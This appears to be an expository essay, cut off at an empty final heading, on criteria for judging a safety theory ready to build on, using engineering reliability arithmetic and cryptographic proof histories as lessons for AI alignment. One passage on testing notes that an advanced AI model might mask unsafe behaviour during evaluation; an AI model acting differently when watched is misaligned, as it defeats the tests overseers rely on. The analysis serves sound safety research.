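# Criteria for judging a safety theory mature enough to build systems on

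## What it means for a theory to be ready to build on

Engineers often have to decide whether a design is safe before anyone has used it. They can do this if they have a theory of safety, which is a set of definitions, models and results from which they can derive that a given kind of system will not fail in a given way. Structural engineers have such a theory for bridges, and control engineers have one for autopilots. In both fields, someone had to judge that the theory was good enough for real systems to depend on it. A maturity criterion is a rule for making that judgment. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, now have proposed theories of their own, and several name or imply a point at which the theory would be ready. Could an outsider tell when a theory had reached that point? We can start with an older theory whose calculations are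 short.

### A footbridge

An engineer is designing a footbridge on a single steel beam, ten metres long and supported at each end. She expects a dense crowd and puts the total load, beam included, at 5 kilonewtons (about half a tonne) per metre. According to beam theory, the bending moment is largest in the middle, where it equals the load per metre times the square of the span, divided by eight. Here that is 5 × 10² / 8, or 62.5 kilonewton-metres. Dividing this by the beam's section modulus, which depends on the shape of its cross-section and is 0.0005 cubic metres here, gives a stress of 125 megapascals. Ordinary structural steel begins to bend permanently at about 250 megapascals, so the beam holds.

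The requirement that the steel must not bend permanently under such a crowd is the specification, a precise statement of the property the system is meant to have. The straight, elastic beam under a still and evenly spread load is the model, the mathematical description within which a proof holds. A model covers the system, its surroundings and any attacker, which is usually not a concern for a footbridge but is for a cipher. The result is a guarantee, a proved statement that a system has a property, given stated assumptions. The margin is the amount by which reality may differ from the model before the guarantee fails. Here it is a factor of two, because the load could double before the steel reached its limit.

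A system can fail even though its safety proof is correct, if the real system differs from the model in the proof. This difference is called a model gap. For example, a model of a bridge may leave out rust or the effect of people walking. London's Millennium Bridge was easily strong enough for the people who crossed it when it opened in June 2000, but their footsteps made it sway sideways, and it closed after two days until engineers could fit dampers. Making a bridge twice as strong as the model requires allows for some rust or a heavier crowd than planned, but it does little to prevent swaying when a crowd falls into step.

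A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and the real product may not match that description, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Older branches of engineering handle all the uncertainty about the match by treating it as additional stress and designing for that. This method requires something that counts as stress, and a system that gets only slightly worse when the stress rises slightly. Software mostly meets neither condition. A program can handle a billion inputs correctly and crash on the next, even though that input looks no more demanding than the others.

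A milestone is an event or result that would show, by a proposal's stated or implied standard, that its theory has reached a stage of readiness. It is a checkable milestone if an informed outsider could use a rule fixed in advance to confirm or deny that it happened. For example, "Beams of this type carry one and a half times their design load for a day without a permanent bend" is checkable, but "We now understand beams" is not, even if it is true.

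### Why not just test it?

One could skip most of the theory for the footbridge and test it by piling on sandbags. This kind of testing stops working as failures become rarer, and it does so at much higher failure rates than people tend to expect.

Littlewood and Strigini say the most frequently quoted requirement is the one for civil airliners, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. As they quote it, the rule left out software faults, an exemption they thought unreasonable. Such a strict limit is justified because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

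Suppose failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in t hours is then e^(−λt). To be 99% confident that the rate is below one in a billion per hour, we need a failure-free test long enough that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 1% chance of passing. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.01 gives t = ln(100)/λ, or about 4.6 billion hours, which is roughly 525,000 years. Even an airliner fleet doesn't fly enough hours to show this. If a fleet has a 10% chance of a failure over its lifetime at that rate, it flies about 100 million hours in total, so 46 such fleets would have to complete their service lives without a failure.

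Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), applied the argument to a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. Observing even one failure would take 1.14 million years with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000. They noted that budgets for expensive fault-tolerant systems rarely cover more than ten units.

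Several assumptions would shorten the wait, but each has limits. The simplest is that many copies running side by side count as one long test. Copies of a program cost little, and a million of them would cut 525,000 years to about six months, a more reasonable length for a test. But the inputs have to resemble those of real use, since a program's reliability in one environment is weak evidence of its reliability in another. Somebody also has to check the answers, and a flight controller that takes ten inputs a second would produce about 170 trillion of them. Running the test faster than real time also helps if the system takes inputs slowly enough, which flight controls do not. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, at a tenth of a second per test, would need only 1.32 years to meet their target.

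Engineers can also be misled if they test a program, fix each bug they find, and project the falling failure rate forward, because the remaining bugs may take far too long to find. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six rounds of repair. If the trend had continued perfectly, the program would have met their target after the 23rd bug, but finding that bug would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data showing that real faults can also be very hard to find: in large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only once in some 5,000 years of execution.

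In one form of redundancy, separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version errs once in a million executions and the errors are independent, two versions will err together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, the chance of failure in an hour is then about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred, so the low figure depends almost entirely on that assumption. In the best-known experiment on independence, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would allow. Butler and Finelli concluded that an experiment can refute independence for mediocre programs but cannot confirm it for excellent ones, because their coincident errors might take a thousand years to appear.

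The rest of the confidence has to come from what an observer believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, for an observer who starts from ignorance, t hours without failure give only a 50:50 chance of another t hours without failure. An engineer who needs a median life of a million hours, and will test for a thousand, must essentially have believed in that figure before the test. They insist that such a belief have a scientific foundation, which in conventional engineering comes from tried design methods based on a well-understood theory. A good theory lets engineers start the test already mostly convinced, but if the theory is wrong, the test will be far too short to correct them.

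The same arithmetic is harder to apply to alignment. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses aviation's one-in-a-billion figure only as an analogy, on the ground that alignment has no base rates, no well-defined failure modes and no system that stays the same over time. An advanced AI model might also mask unsafe behaviour during evaluation. The formula above would then be invalid, because it assumes that failures are as frequent during evaluation as at other times.

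### Building first

It can be reasonable to build something important without a theory. Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Carnot published the first real theory of heat engines in 1824. The laws of thermodynamics took shape around 1850.

As high-pressure steam spread in the first half of the nineteenth century, boilers often exploded, with terrible results. Engineers then knew little about how pressure built up inside a boiler or what corrosion did to the metal, and they learned much of what they later knew from the explosions.

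Designers can also learn from use in more orderly ways. Littlewood and Strigini describe designers who keep things simple, change as little as possible from one generation to the next, and replace whichever part proved weakest. Complex software can become very reliable in service. American telephone switches reportedly kept downtime to three minutes a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Building on a theory is therefore one of several ways to achieve reliability.

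Experience can justify confidence only if people survive failures and learn from them, and if the next product resembles the last. Whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would allow for such failures is disputed. Even when both conditions hold, the inference is weak. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and the observer started from ignorance, the standard estimate of the chance that the eleventh attempt fails is 1 in 12, far higher than one in a billion.

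### Readiness levels

Engineers have a common scale for maturity, called technology readiness levels. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the scale in 1974 with seven levels, which had no formal definitions until 1989. NASA expanded it to nine levels in the 1990s. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* places a technology at level 1 when someone has observed and reported its basic principles. At level 4 a component works in the laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in a relevant environment, and at level 9 the actual system has completed successful missions.

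NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, calls a technology readiness level, at its most basic, "a description of the performance history". A team assigns a level by asking what has been demonstrated and under what conditions. Two of the rules are sensibly strict. A system takes the level of its least mature part, and a proven system that moves to a new environment or architecture drops from level 9 to level 5, at least until engineers have shown that the new setting is close to the old one. The second rule guards against model gaps, and many theories would benefit from an equivalent.

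NASA concedes that deciding what counts as a "relevant environment" takes judgment and that the words mean different things in different disciplines. A deeper limit is that the levels measure what has been demonstrated, not whether a theory is true. Newcomen's engine would have earned a 9 without thermodynamics to explain it, while a correct and important theorem that nobody has yet used would rate near the bottom. A 9 also doesn't imply extreme reliability. By the formula above, a part that has flown a hundred missions without failing has a failure rate below about 5% per mission, at 99% confidence.

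CeSIA's textbook chapter *AGI Safety* applies the scale to alignment and puts most proposed solutions at very low levels. It also says that researchers disagree about what a solution should look like. That makes the grade hard to use, because nobody can say what the level 9 system would be. It is also hard to see how a safety theory could reach the upper levels if the system's failure would be irreversible, because those levels require trials in the operational environment, and the first trial would already take the risk that the theory was supposed to justify.

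### Paradigms

People in alignment more often borrow their terms from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that an immature science consists of competing schools that spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. Then one school solves some of the shared problems so impressively that the others join it. Its solution becomes an exemplar, or paradigm, which supplies new puzzles, guides researchers in solving them, and sets the standard for judging the answers. Steady, cumulative "normal science" follows until enough stubborn anomalies build up to cause a crisis.

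On a common view, alignment does not yet have a theory that is ready to build on. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition by the research group Dovetail, explains that the field has this label because it lacks a generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, though researchers broadly agree on the cluster of problems. If that is right, milestones will be hard to set, because two camps with no common standard for a solved problem will struggle to agree in advance on how to tell when one is solved.

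Not everyone accepts the label "pre-paradigmatic", even for parts of the field. Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argued that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally, took nearly all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience. On his reading, it has had a paradigm from the start and has recently entered a crisis, partly because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a "feature", its basic unit. He grants that the choice is subjective, and that someone who sees the same work as a branch of machine learning could validly call it pre-paradigmatic. Because the label depends on the observer's background, it can't serve as a checkable milestone.

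Consensus would be a poor criterion for maturity. Astronomers worked for some fourteen centuries within Ptolemy's system, which put the Earth at the centre, and Kuhn includes Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions among his examples of paradigms. Kuhn also denied that a theory's greater success at solving puzzles shows that it is nearer the truth. An engineer needs to know how far wrong a theory can be before something breaks, and cannot learn that from agreement among specialists.

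### Six questions

Anyone asked to rely on a theory, whether it concerns ciphers, flight controls or AI models, can ask its backers six questions.

1. Is there a precise definition of the property? No system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim has to spell out which ones it covers, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends. "Safe" is not a specification. "No permanent bend under 5 kilonewtons per metre" is.

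2. What has anyone proved, and on what assumptions? The list of assumptions matters as much as the theorem, and it is usually the part that drops out when people repeat the result.

3. How did people test the assumptions? A steel sample can go into a testing machine. Other assumptions are harder to catch out. In one of Butler and Finelli's scenarios, engineers test three program versions for a hundred years, most likely see no coincident error, and are still wrong about the failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

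4. How large is the margin, and against what? Some guarantees weaken gradually as the world departs from the model. Others are worth nothing once a single assumption is false.

5. Who decided, and on what evidence? It makes a difference whether the judges were the theory's inventors or people with a reason to find fault. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study (an attempt by outsiders to break the thing) of its central claim. With ten papers and one coder the true share could be as high as 28%, but it is unlikely to be the norm.

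6. How did errors come to light, and at what cost? A colleague who finds a hole in a proof before anyone has built on it costs the author some embarrassment. The boilermakers of the nineteenth century often had to wait for the explosion.

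## Cryptography: when a security proof justifies a standard

Cryptographers design methods for keeping messages private and detecting forgeries, even when an attacker is trying to defeat them. Until the 1980s they learned what was safe much as the boilermakers did. Somebody proposed a cipher, others attacked it, and if it survived long enough, people trusted it. *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2016) recalls a four-act play written to introduce Kerberos, MIT's system for logging in over a network. A developer called Athena presents her design, a friendly adversary called Euripides breaks it, and she repairs it. They repeat this many times, until Euripides has no complaints left and the protocol is finished.

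This criterion works fairly well for a few basic ciphers that many people have attacked for decades. But engineers build many larger systems out of those ciphers, and few of these systems get as much scrutiny. Bellare (1999) observed in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* that nobody had convincingly broken the good basic ciphers, while many of the protocols built on them had failed. For example, one way to encrypt a long message is to cut it into blocks and encrypt each one separately under the same key. Identical blocks then produce identical ciphertext, so an eavesdropper can see every repetition, however good the cipher is.

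### Defining a secret

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt it. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, compared the methods of the time to a handkerchief over the face, which hides the wearer from strangers but not from their mother, and leaves their height and hair colour visible to everyone. If a method always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, an eavesdropper who expects either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both with the published key and see which one matches.

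Goldwasser and Micali replaced the vague idea of secrecy with a guessing game. In the game's usual form today, the attacker chooses two messages of equal length. The sender encrypts one at random and hands over the ciphertext, and the attacker guesses which message it contains. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. The journal version of their work, *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), proves that if a scheme passes this test, whatever an eavesdropper can efficiently work out about a message from the ciphertext, she could have worked out without it.

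Their own scheme encrypts one bit at a time, using a number that is the product of two secret primes. For example, the key's owner might publish 77, which is 7 × 11, along with the number 6. To send a 0, the sender picks a random number, squares it, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 77. Picking 10 gives 100, which leaves 23 as the ciphertext. To send a 1, the sender multiplies the square by 6 before dividing, which gives 600 and leaves 61. A different random number would produce different ciphertexts for the same bits. The owner can quickly tell whether a ciphertext is a square modulo 77, because squares leave only certain remainders when divided by 7 and by 11. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to tell without knowing the primes, and Gauss had already discussed the problem in 1801.

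The belief that no efficient method exists is a hardness assumption. A reduction ties the scheme to it, by proving that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve the hard problem. With some made-up numbers, Goldwasser and Micali's reduction goes like this:

1. Suppose a program can tell apart the encryptions of two 100-bit messages. It prints a 1 for 60% of the encryptions of the first message and 40% of the encryptions of the second.
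2. Change the first message into the second one bit at a time. This takes at most 100 steps, and the rate falls by 20 percentage points along the way, so at least one step accounts for 0.2 points or more. Trial runs can find that step.
3. The messages just before and after it differ in a single bit, say the 37th. Take a number z that may or may not be a square. Encrypt the other 99 bits normally and put z in the 37th place.
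4. If z is a square, the result is a proper encryption of the message with a 0 in that place. If not, it is an encryption of the message with a 1. The program's output is therefore a guess about z, and it is right about 50.1% of the time.
5. Multiply z by a fresh random square, which does not change the answer, and run the program again. After about four million runs the majority answer is almost certainly right.

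A program that reads messages can therefore be used to recognise squares, so if recognising squares is impossible, reading messages is too. Bellare thinks the usual name for this approach, "provable security", is somewhat misleading, because nobody proves a scheme secure outright. He sometimes says "reductionist security" instead. He also thinks the central step is probably the definition, which involves no proof.

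The attacker in this model only listens. An attacker who can also tamper with ciphertexts can flip the encrypted bit without knowing what it is. For example, multiplying 23 by 6 gives 138, which leaves 61 when divided by 77, and this turns the encrypted 0 into an encrypted 1. Later definitions gave the attacker more power. In an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can have any ciphertext decrypted except the target itself, both before and after seeing the target. Shoup, in *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), reported general agreement that security against this attack was the right definition for public-key encryption.

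### How much hardness survives the reduction

At first this work had little effect on products, partly because encryption made messages much larger. With a 2,048-bit modulus, Goldwasser and Micali's scheme would turn a one-kilobyte message into two megabytes. The theorems were also about what happens as keys grow without limit, but an engineer has to pick a specific key length.

In the 1990s Bellare and Rogaway started to put numbers into the proofs, an approach called concrete security. Suppose that the best method for solving the hard problem takes 2^128 operations, and that the reduction turns any attack into a solution that takes 2^40 times as many operations as the attack. An attack taking fewer than 2^88 operations would then solve the problem in fewer than 2^128, contradicting the assumption, so the proof guarantees that any attack takes at least 2^88 operations. A computer that does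 a billion billion operations a second would need about ten trillion years for 2^128 operations, but only about ten years for 2^88.

The scheme may be much stronger than its guarantee, because the loss can come from a clumsy proof rather than a real weakness. But an engineer who wants a guarantee of 2^128 steps must start from a problem that takes 2^168 steps to solve, which means longer keys and a slower system. The four million runs in the reduction above are a loss of this kind, by a factor of about 2^22.

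Concrete security also measures how a guarantee weakens with use. A message authentication code is a short tag that lets a receiver who shares a secret key with the sender detect tampering. Bellare, Joe Kilian and Rogaway analysed CBC-MAC, a common way of making such tags from a block cipher. If an attacker sees tags for q messages of m blocks each, and the cipher works on n-bit blocks, the chance of a forgery is at most 2m²q²/2^n more than the chance of breaking the cipher. Rogaway gives the example of a billion one-kilobyte messages under AES, the current standard cipher, which has 128-bit blocks. Here q is about 2^30 and m is 2^6, so the extra risk is at most about 2^−55. DES, the older standard, has 64-bit blocks, which doubles m for the same traffic. The formula then gives about 2^11, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed one.

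The formula is also close to the truth, since known attacks forge tags after about 2^(n/2) messages. The margin therefore shrinks at a known rate, so engineers can change the key before it runs out. But the proof requires all messages to have the same length, and CBC-MAC is insecure if their lengths vary.

### A gap in the proof for OAEP

RSA, the best-known public-key function, always gives the same output for the same input, so the sender must mix in some randomness first. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, a way to do this, with what people took to be a proof that it was secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks. The proof was in the random oracle model, which treats a hash function (a fixed public scrambling procedure) as truly random. Bellare conceded that a proof in this model was weaker than a standard proof but thought it better than nothing.

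In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher published a chosen-ciphertext attack on the older padding in PKCS#1, a standard that web browsers used. RSA Corporation put OAEP into the next version, and Bellare reports that it did so because of the proof. The attack did not work on OAEP, even though OAEP's designers had never thought of it.

The 1994 proof of OAEP's security had a gap. OAEP adds a string of zeros to the message, scrambles the result using a random string r, and applies RSA. The receiver rejects any ciphertext that doesn't decrypt to a message with the zeros in place. According to the proof, an attacker could pass this check only by choosing r and doing the scrambling himself. He would then already know the message and learn nothing from its decryption. But the attacker also has the target ciphertext, which someone else made using an r he doesn't know. If he can change the message inside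 it while keeping r and the zeros the same, the altered ciphertext passes the check, and he gets back the decryption of a closely related message. The proof covered only attackers who lose access to decryption once they receive the target ciphertext.

The proof was meant to work for any one-way function of RSA's general kind. Shoup described a hypothetical function of this kind for which the alteration succeeds. He could not show that such a function exists, but he constructed an artificial setting in which one does. Standard reductions would remain valid in that setting, so no standard reduction can prove OAEP secure in general. OAEP turned out to be safe with RSA, "essentially by accident, rather than by design". Shoup proved this for one choice of RSA key, and *RSA–OAEP Is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, 2004) proved it for all of them. The 2004 proof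 assumes that an attacker cannot recover even a certain part of the function's input, which for RSA follows from the usual assumption.

The repaired proof came with a large loss. In its main theorem, the reduction evaluates the RSA function once for every pair of queries that the attacker makes to two hash functions. An attacker who makes 2^60 queries to each would force 2^120 evaluations. Factoring a 1,024-bit RSA key, a typical size then, takes about 2^80 operations by the usual estimate, so the reduction would be slower than breaking the key directly, and the proof gives no useful guarantee at that size.

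Nobody lost any data over this. One reader had carefully checked the proof about six years after it appeared, when the scheme was already an industry standard. By June 2001, Ashwood was quoting Shoup's abstract on a W3C standards mailing list.

### SSH and the packet that arrives in pieces

Administrators use SSH to log in to remote machines. In 2002 Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre analysed how it encrypts its packets, found a weakness, and proved that modified versions were secure. In their model, the receiver gets a whole packet, decrypts it, and either accepts or rejects it.

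Real packets arrive in pieces. An SSH packet begins with an encrypted 32-bit length field. The receiver must decrypt this field to find out how much data to wait for, and can check the authentication tag only when all the data has arrived. *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) describes an attack that exploits this delay. The attacker copies an encrypted block from earlier in the session and sends it as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts the block and reads its first 32 bits as a length. The attacker then sends data a little at a time until the server reports an error, and the amount sent reveals those 32 bits, after a simple correction.

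Most attempts fail because a random length is usually invalid. OpenSSH, the dominant implementation, rejected lengths above 2^18 bytes, so the first 14 of the 32 bits had to be zero. A random block passes that check with probability 2^−14, or 1 in 16,384, and the attacker then knows 14 bits. The length must also fit the cipher's 16-byte blocks, which cuts the chance of learning all 32 bits to 2^−18, or 1 in 262,144. Failed attempts are easy to notice because the attack ends the victim's session, as CERT/CC, the American clearing house for software flaws, noted. But The Register (2009) pointed out that some programs reconnect several times a second. If a program reconnected three times a second and sent the same password in the same place each time, an attacker would expect to get 32 bits of the password in about a day.

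The 2002 theorem remained true, but its model left out a detail of how the receiver reads its input, and an attack exploited this model gap. Unlike a footbridge, which meets its model gaps by accident, a cryptographic system faces attackers who look for them. Degabriele, Paterson and Watson warned in *Provable Security in the Real World* (2011) that leaving out one fine-grained detail can greatly change how an analysis applies in practice. Bellare had already listed some larger omissions in 1999, including attacks that time a computation or measure its power use.

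About a year after the 2009 attack on SSH, Paterson and Watson repaired the theory. In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (2010), they built a new model of SSH to bring the proofs closer to the attacks, and used it to analyse another of SSH's encryption modes. Many servers remained vulnerable for years. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (2016), scanned the internet in late 2015 and found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable to the 2009 attack. A further 20,000 had the fix but were vulnerable to a new attack that bypassed it.

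### OCB2

OCB2 encrypts and authenticates a message in one fast pass. Rogaway published it in 2004 with a security proof, and ISO, the international standards organisation, adopted it in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed how an attacker who obtains the encryption of one message can forge another, and confirmed the attack on reference code. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019), in a longer *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, broke its confidentiality as well.

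OCB2 hides each block with a secret mask that depends on the block's position. It applies the mask both before and after the cipher for most blocks, but only before the cipher for the last block. The theorem about this masked cipher holds only if no position is treated in both ways. An attacker can violate that condition by cutting a two-block ciphertext down to one block, so that the first block becomes the last. The receiver then treats the first position as the last block, although the sender did not, and the attacker can calculate a valid tag from text they already know.

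The designers had a correct theorem but broke one of its conditions when they used it. As with OAEP, anyone could have found the mistake by reading, but this one went unnoticed for 14 years and was disastrous. Inoue and Minematsu remark that OCB2 had been studied extensively and that people believed in it because of its proofs. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein called the story "terrifying" when the news came out, but also noted that Rogaway had for years been recommending a later version, OCB3 (Bernstein 2018). The attacks do not affect OCB3.

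### TLS 1.3: analysis before release

TLS protects most traffic on the web. Its designers used to publish a version, wait for attacks and patch it, and a great many attacks followed the release of version 1.2 in 2008. For version 1.3, the working group at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, changed the process so that researchers studied successive drafts while the design could still change. *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS* (Paterson and van der Merwe, 2016) describes this approach as analysis prior to deployment.

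This exposed a flaw before release. Cremers, Horvat and colleagues modelled drafts 10 and 21 in Tamarin, a program that searches for either a proof or an attack. They found that adding a proposed feature to draft 10, one that let clients prove their identity late in a session, would allow an attacker to impersonate a client. The working group could fix this by editing the draft, whereas the SSH fix had required administrators around the world to update their servers.

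Cryptographers had also changed the specification to fit how people used encryption. Rogaway admits that the definition he helped write in 1997 covered only privacy, while users assumed encryption would also expose tampering. Users also often needed to authenticate an address without encrypting it, and they routinely failed to supply the fresh random bits that the definition required. Between 2000 and 2006, he and his colleagues wrote a new definition that allowed for all three. TLS 1.3 permits only schemes of the new type.

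The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018. Within a year, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron had found an attack, which they called "Selfie", that the analyses had missed. It works against two machines, Alice and Bob, that share a secret key in advance and can each act as client or server. An attacker reflects Alice's messages back to her, and she ends up in a secure session with herself, believing she is talking to Bob. The proofs had assumed that each such key belonged to one client and one server in fixed roles. This was another model gap, though much narrower than the one in SSH, and users can close it by never using one key in both roles.

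The working group now also has a Formal Analysis Triage Team, specialists who advise whether a proposed change needs fresh analysis. In June, Sardar (2026) put the team's initials in the subject line of a message to the group's mailing list, in a discussion of how robust TLS 1.3 is with new key exchange methods meant to resist quantum computers. The proofs for TLS 1.3 evidently need to be maintained as long as the protocol keeps changing.

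### Are the proofs worth having?

*Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes first circulated in 2004, argues that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers. Critics also worry that a proof discourages further study, since few people want to spend a year attacking something already "proved". Goldreich (2006) replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, which opens with the engineer Isidor Goldreich's remark that one can build a cabin without foundations but not a lasting building. He called these claims "utterly wrong" and said they rested on philosophical mistakes.

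The two sides disagreed less about the facts than this suggests. Bellare's essay, published before the dispute, already warned that cryptographers might prove security for the wrong problem or in the wrong model, that assumptions might fail, and that software might have bugs. The two sides still disagreed about whether proofs tend to direct scrutiny or replace it.

OCB2 is good evidence for the critics. OAEP fits their case less well, since it withstood an attack its designers had not foreseen, and Shoup could find the gap only because there was a precise claim to check. The unproved padding it replaced did worse. A fair comparison is hard, because the people who write proofs may also be better designers. On this record, a correct proof is strong evidence against every attack inside its model, including those nobody has thought of yet, but weak evidence that the model is right. The cryptographer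 Wei Dai has since used this history to argue against relying on proofs of AI safety.

### What made a proved scheme acceptable

The scheme with the best proof did not usually become the standard. Several years before OAEP, Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had designed a scheme that resists chosen-ciphertext attacks if RSA is hard, without modelling a hash function as a random oracle. Bellare, who co-designed OAEP, judged their guarantee superior to his own. But their scheme was many orders of magnitude less efficient than anything practical, while OAEP was as efficient as the padding it replaced. A third candidate, by Ronald Cramer and Shoup, also avoided random oracles, but it took about five times as long to decrypt and relied on a newer and less studied hardness assumption.

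In practice, a proof helped people choose between similarly efficient schemes, and they often looked for a replacement only after a public failure. PKCS#1 changed after Bleichenbacher's attack, and TLS changed after years of attacks on version 1.2. According to *Securing the Standards*, a dissertation from the University of California, San Diego, formal proofs have become an important part of how standards bodies validate algorithms, but the abstractions in those proofs sometimes differ significantly from what people deploy.

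Standards bodies do not seem to have had a written rule for when a proof was good enough, but over time they got better at finding people with a reason to disagree. OAEP went into PKCS#1 based on its designers' own proof, whereas several independent teams examined TLS 1.3 with different methods. Cryptographers also run open competitions, in which each team has an incentive to break the others' entries. The CAESAR competition for authenticated encryption drew 57 submissions, of which 15 remained in the third round when Rogaway wrote about it in 2016.

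Standards bodies could also reverse their decisions, which helped. The ISO standard that contained OCB2 offered other methods, so ISO could withdraw OCB2 and leave the rest in place. Withdrawal protects only future messages, however, because an attacker who has recorded old traffic may still learn to decrypt it.

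## Post-quantum cryptography: choosing which hardness assumptions to trust

A reduction guarantees security only if the hardness assumption behind it is true. Nobody has proved any of the assumptions behind public-key encryption, and a proof would also settle P versus NP. Cryptographers instead rely on problems that able people have tried and failed to solve for years. Factoring, the problem behind RSA, has the longest record, which the security researcher Steven Bellovin puts at about 350 years in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026).

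A problem's record of resisting attack reflects only the tools attackers have had. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly and could also break elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer and more efficient alternative to RSA. Nobody is known to have built one that large, but an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them if one is built. The US standards agency NIST therefore set out to find replacements that ordinary computers could run and quantum computers could not break. It had to choose among schemes based on problems with much shorter records than factoring.

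### NIST's criteria

In December 2016, NIST called for proposals for post-quantum algorithms. It ranked security first, then performance, then practical matters such as simplicity and flexibility. For general encryption, it asked for security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks in which the attacker can obtain up to 2^64 decryptions. It also defined five security levels by comparison with existing ciphers. At the lowest level, breaking a scheme must be at least as hard as finding a 128-bit AES key, which NIST estimated would take about 2^143 elementary operations on a non-quantum computer.

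The call was less exact about how to tell whether a scheme met a level. NIST said that simple schemes tend to be better understood than complex ones, and that it would prefer designs with an established body of research to repeatedly patched ones. It did not say how many years or failed attacks would be enough. It also declined to call the process a competition, partly because it might be impossible to say which of two good candidates was better.

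Of 82 submissions, NIST accepted 69 as complete, and outsiders broke several of them within weeks. NIST kept 26 for the second round in 2019 and 15 for the third in 2020. In July 2022 it chose Kyber for encryption and three signature schemes, Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+. All but SPHINCS+ rely on structured lattices, which the next part explains. Some companies adopted Kyber before the standard was final. The Hacker News (2024) reported in May that Zoom was introducing it for video meetings. In August NIST published Kyber as the standard ML-KEM and Dilithium as ML-DSA. In March 2025 it added HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup in case ML-KEM failed.

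### Two late breaks

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed Rainbow in 2005, and it became one of three signature schemes among the finalists in the third round of NIST's process. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many variables, which a signer can solve because they have a hidden two-layer structure. In February 2022, five years into the process, Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. He found that for about one random guess in 16, an attacker could use the layers to discard most of the variables and solve what remained. Recovering a secret key at the lowest security level, with the second-round settings, took an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop.

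SIKE was broken faster. It was based on a 2011 design by David Jao and Luca De Feo, in which the secret is a map between two elliptic curves. On 5 July 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth round of study. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, whose attack broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core and the largest in less than a day.

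SIKE had to publish where the secret map sends certain points so that two people could arrive at the same key. Castryck and Decru combined that information with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in a branch of geometry that few cryptographers followed. This let them check a guess about one part of the map without knowing the rest. In the smallest version, one party's secret amounts to 137 digits with three possible values each, or about 2^217 combinations. An attacker who can check the digits almost one at a time needs only a few hundred tests. Christophe Petit had given a warning in 2017, when he used the published points to attack some unusual variants, though not SIKE itself.

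Both breaks came before NIST had standardised either scheme, the attackers published at once, and NIST had held SIKE back for more study, so the process arguably worked. But Rainbow was broken only months before NIST might have selected it, and nothing in the process guaranteed that Beullens would find his attack in time. Two of the 15 third-round schemes, which had passed the same earlier rounds as the eventual winners, were each broken on a single ordinary computer within about two years of reaching the third round.

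Age alone does not explain which schemes survived. Oded Regev introduced the main lattice problem behind ML-KEM in 2005, the same year as Rainbow. But far more researchers had worked on the lattice problem, and it did not require anyone to publish extra facts about the secret, as SIKE did. Those are good reasons to trust it more, but they depend on judgments about the attackers and the design, which a count of years leaves out.

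### Structured lattices

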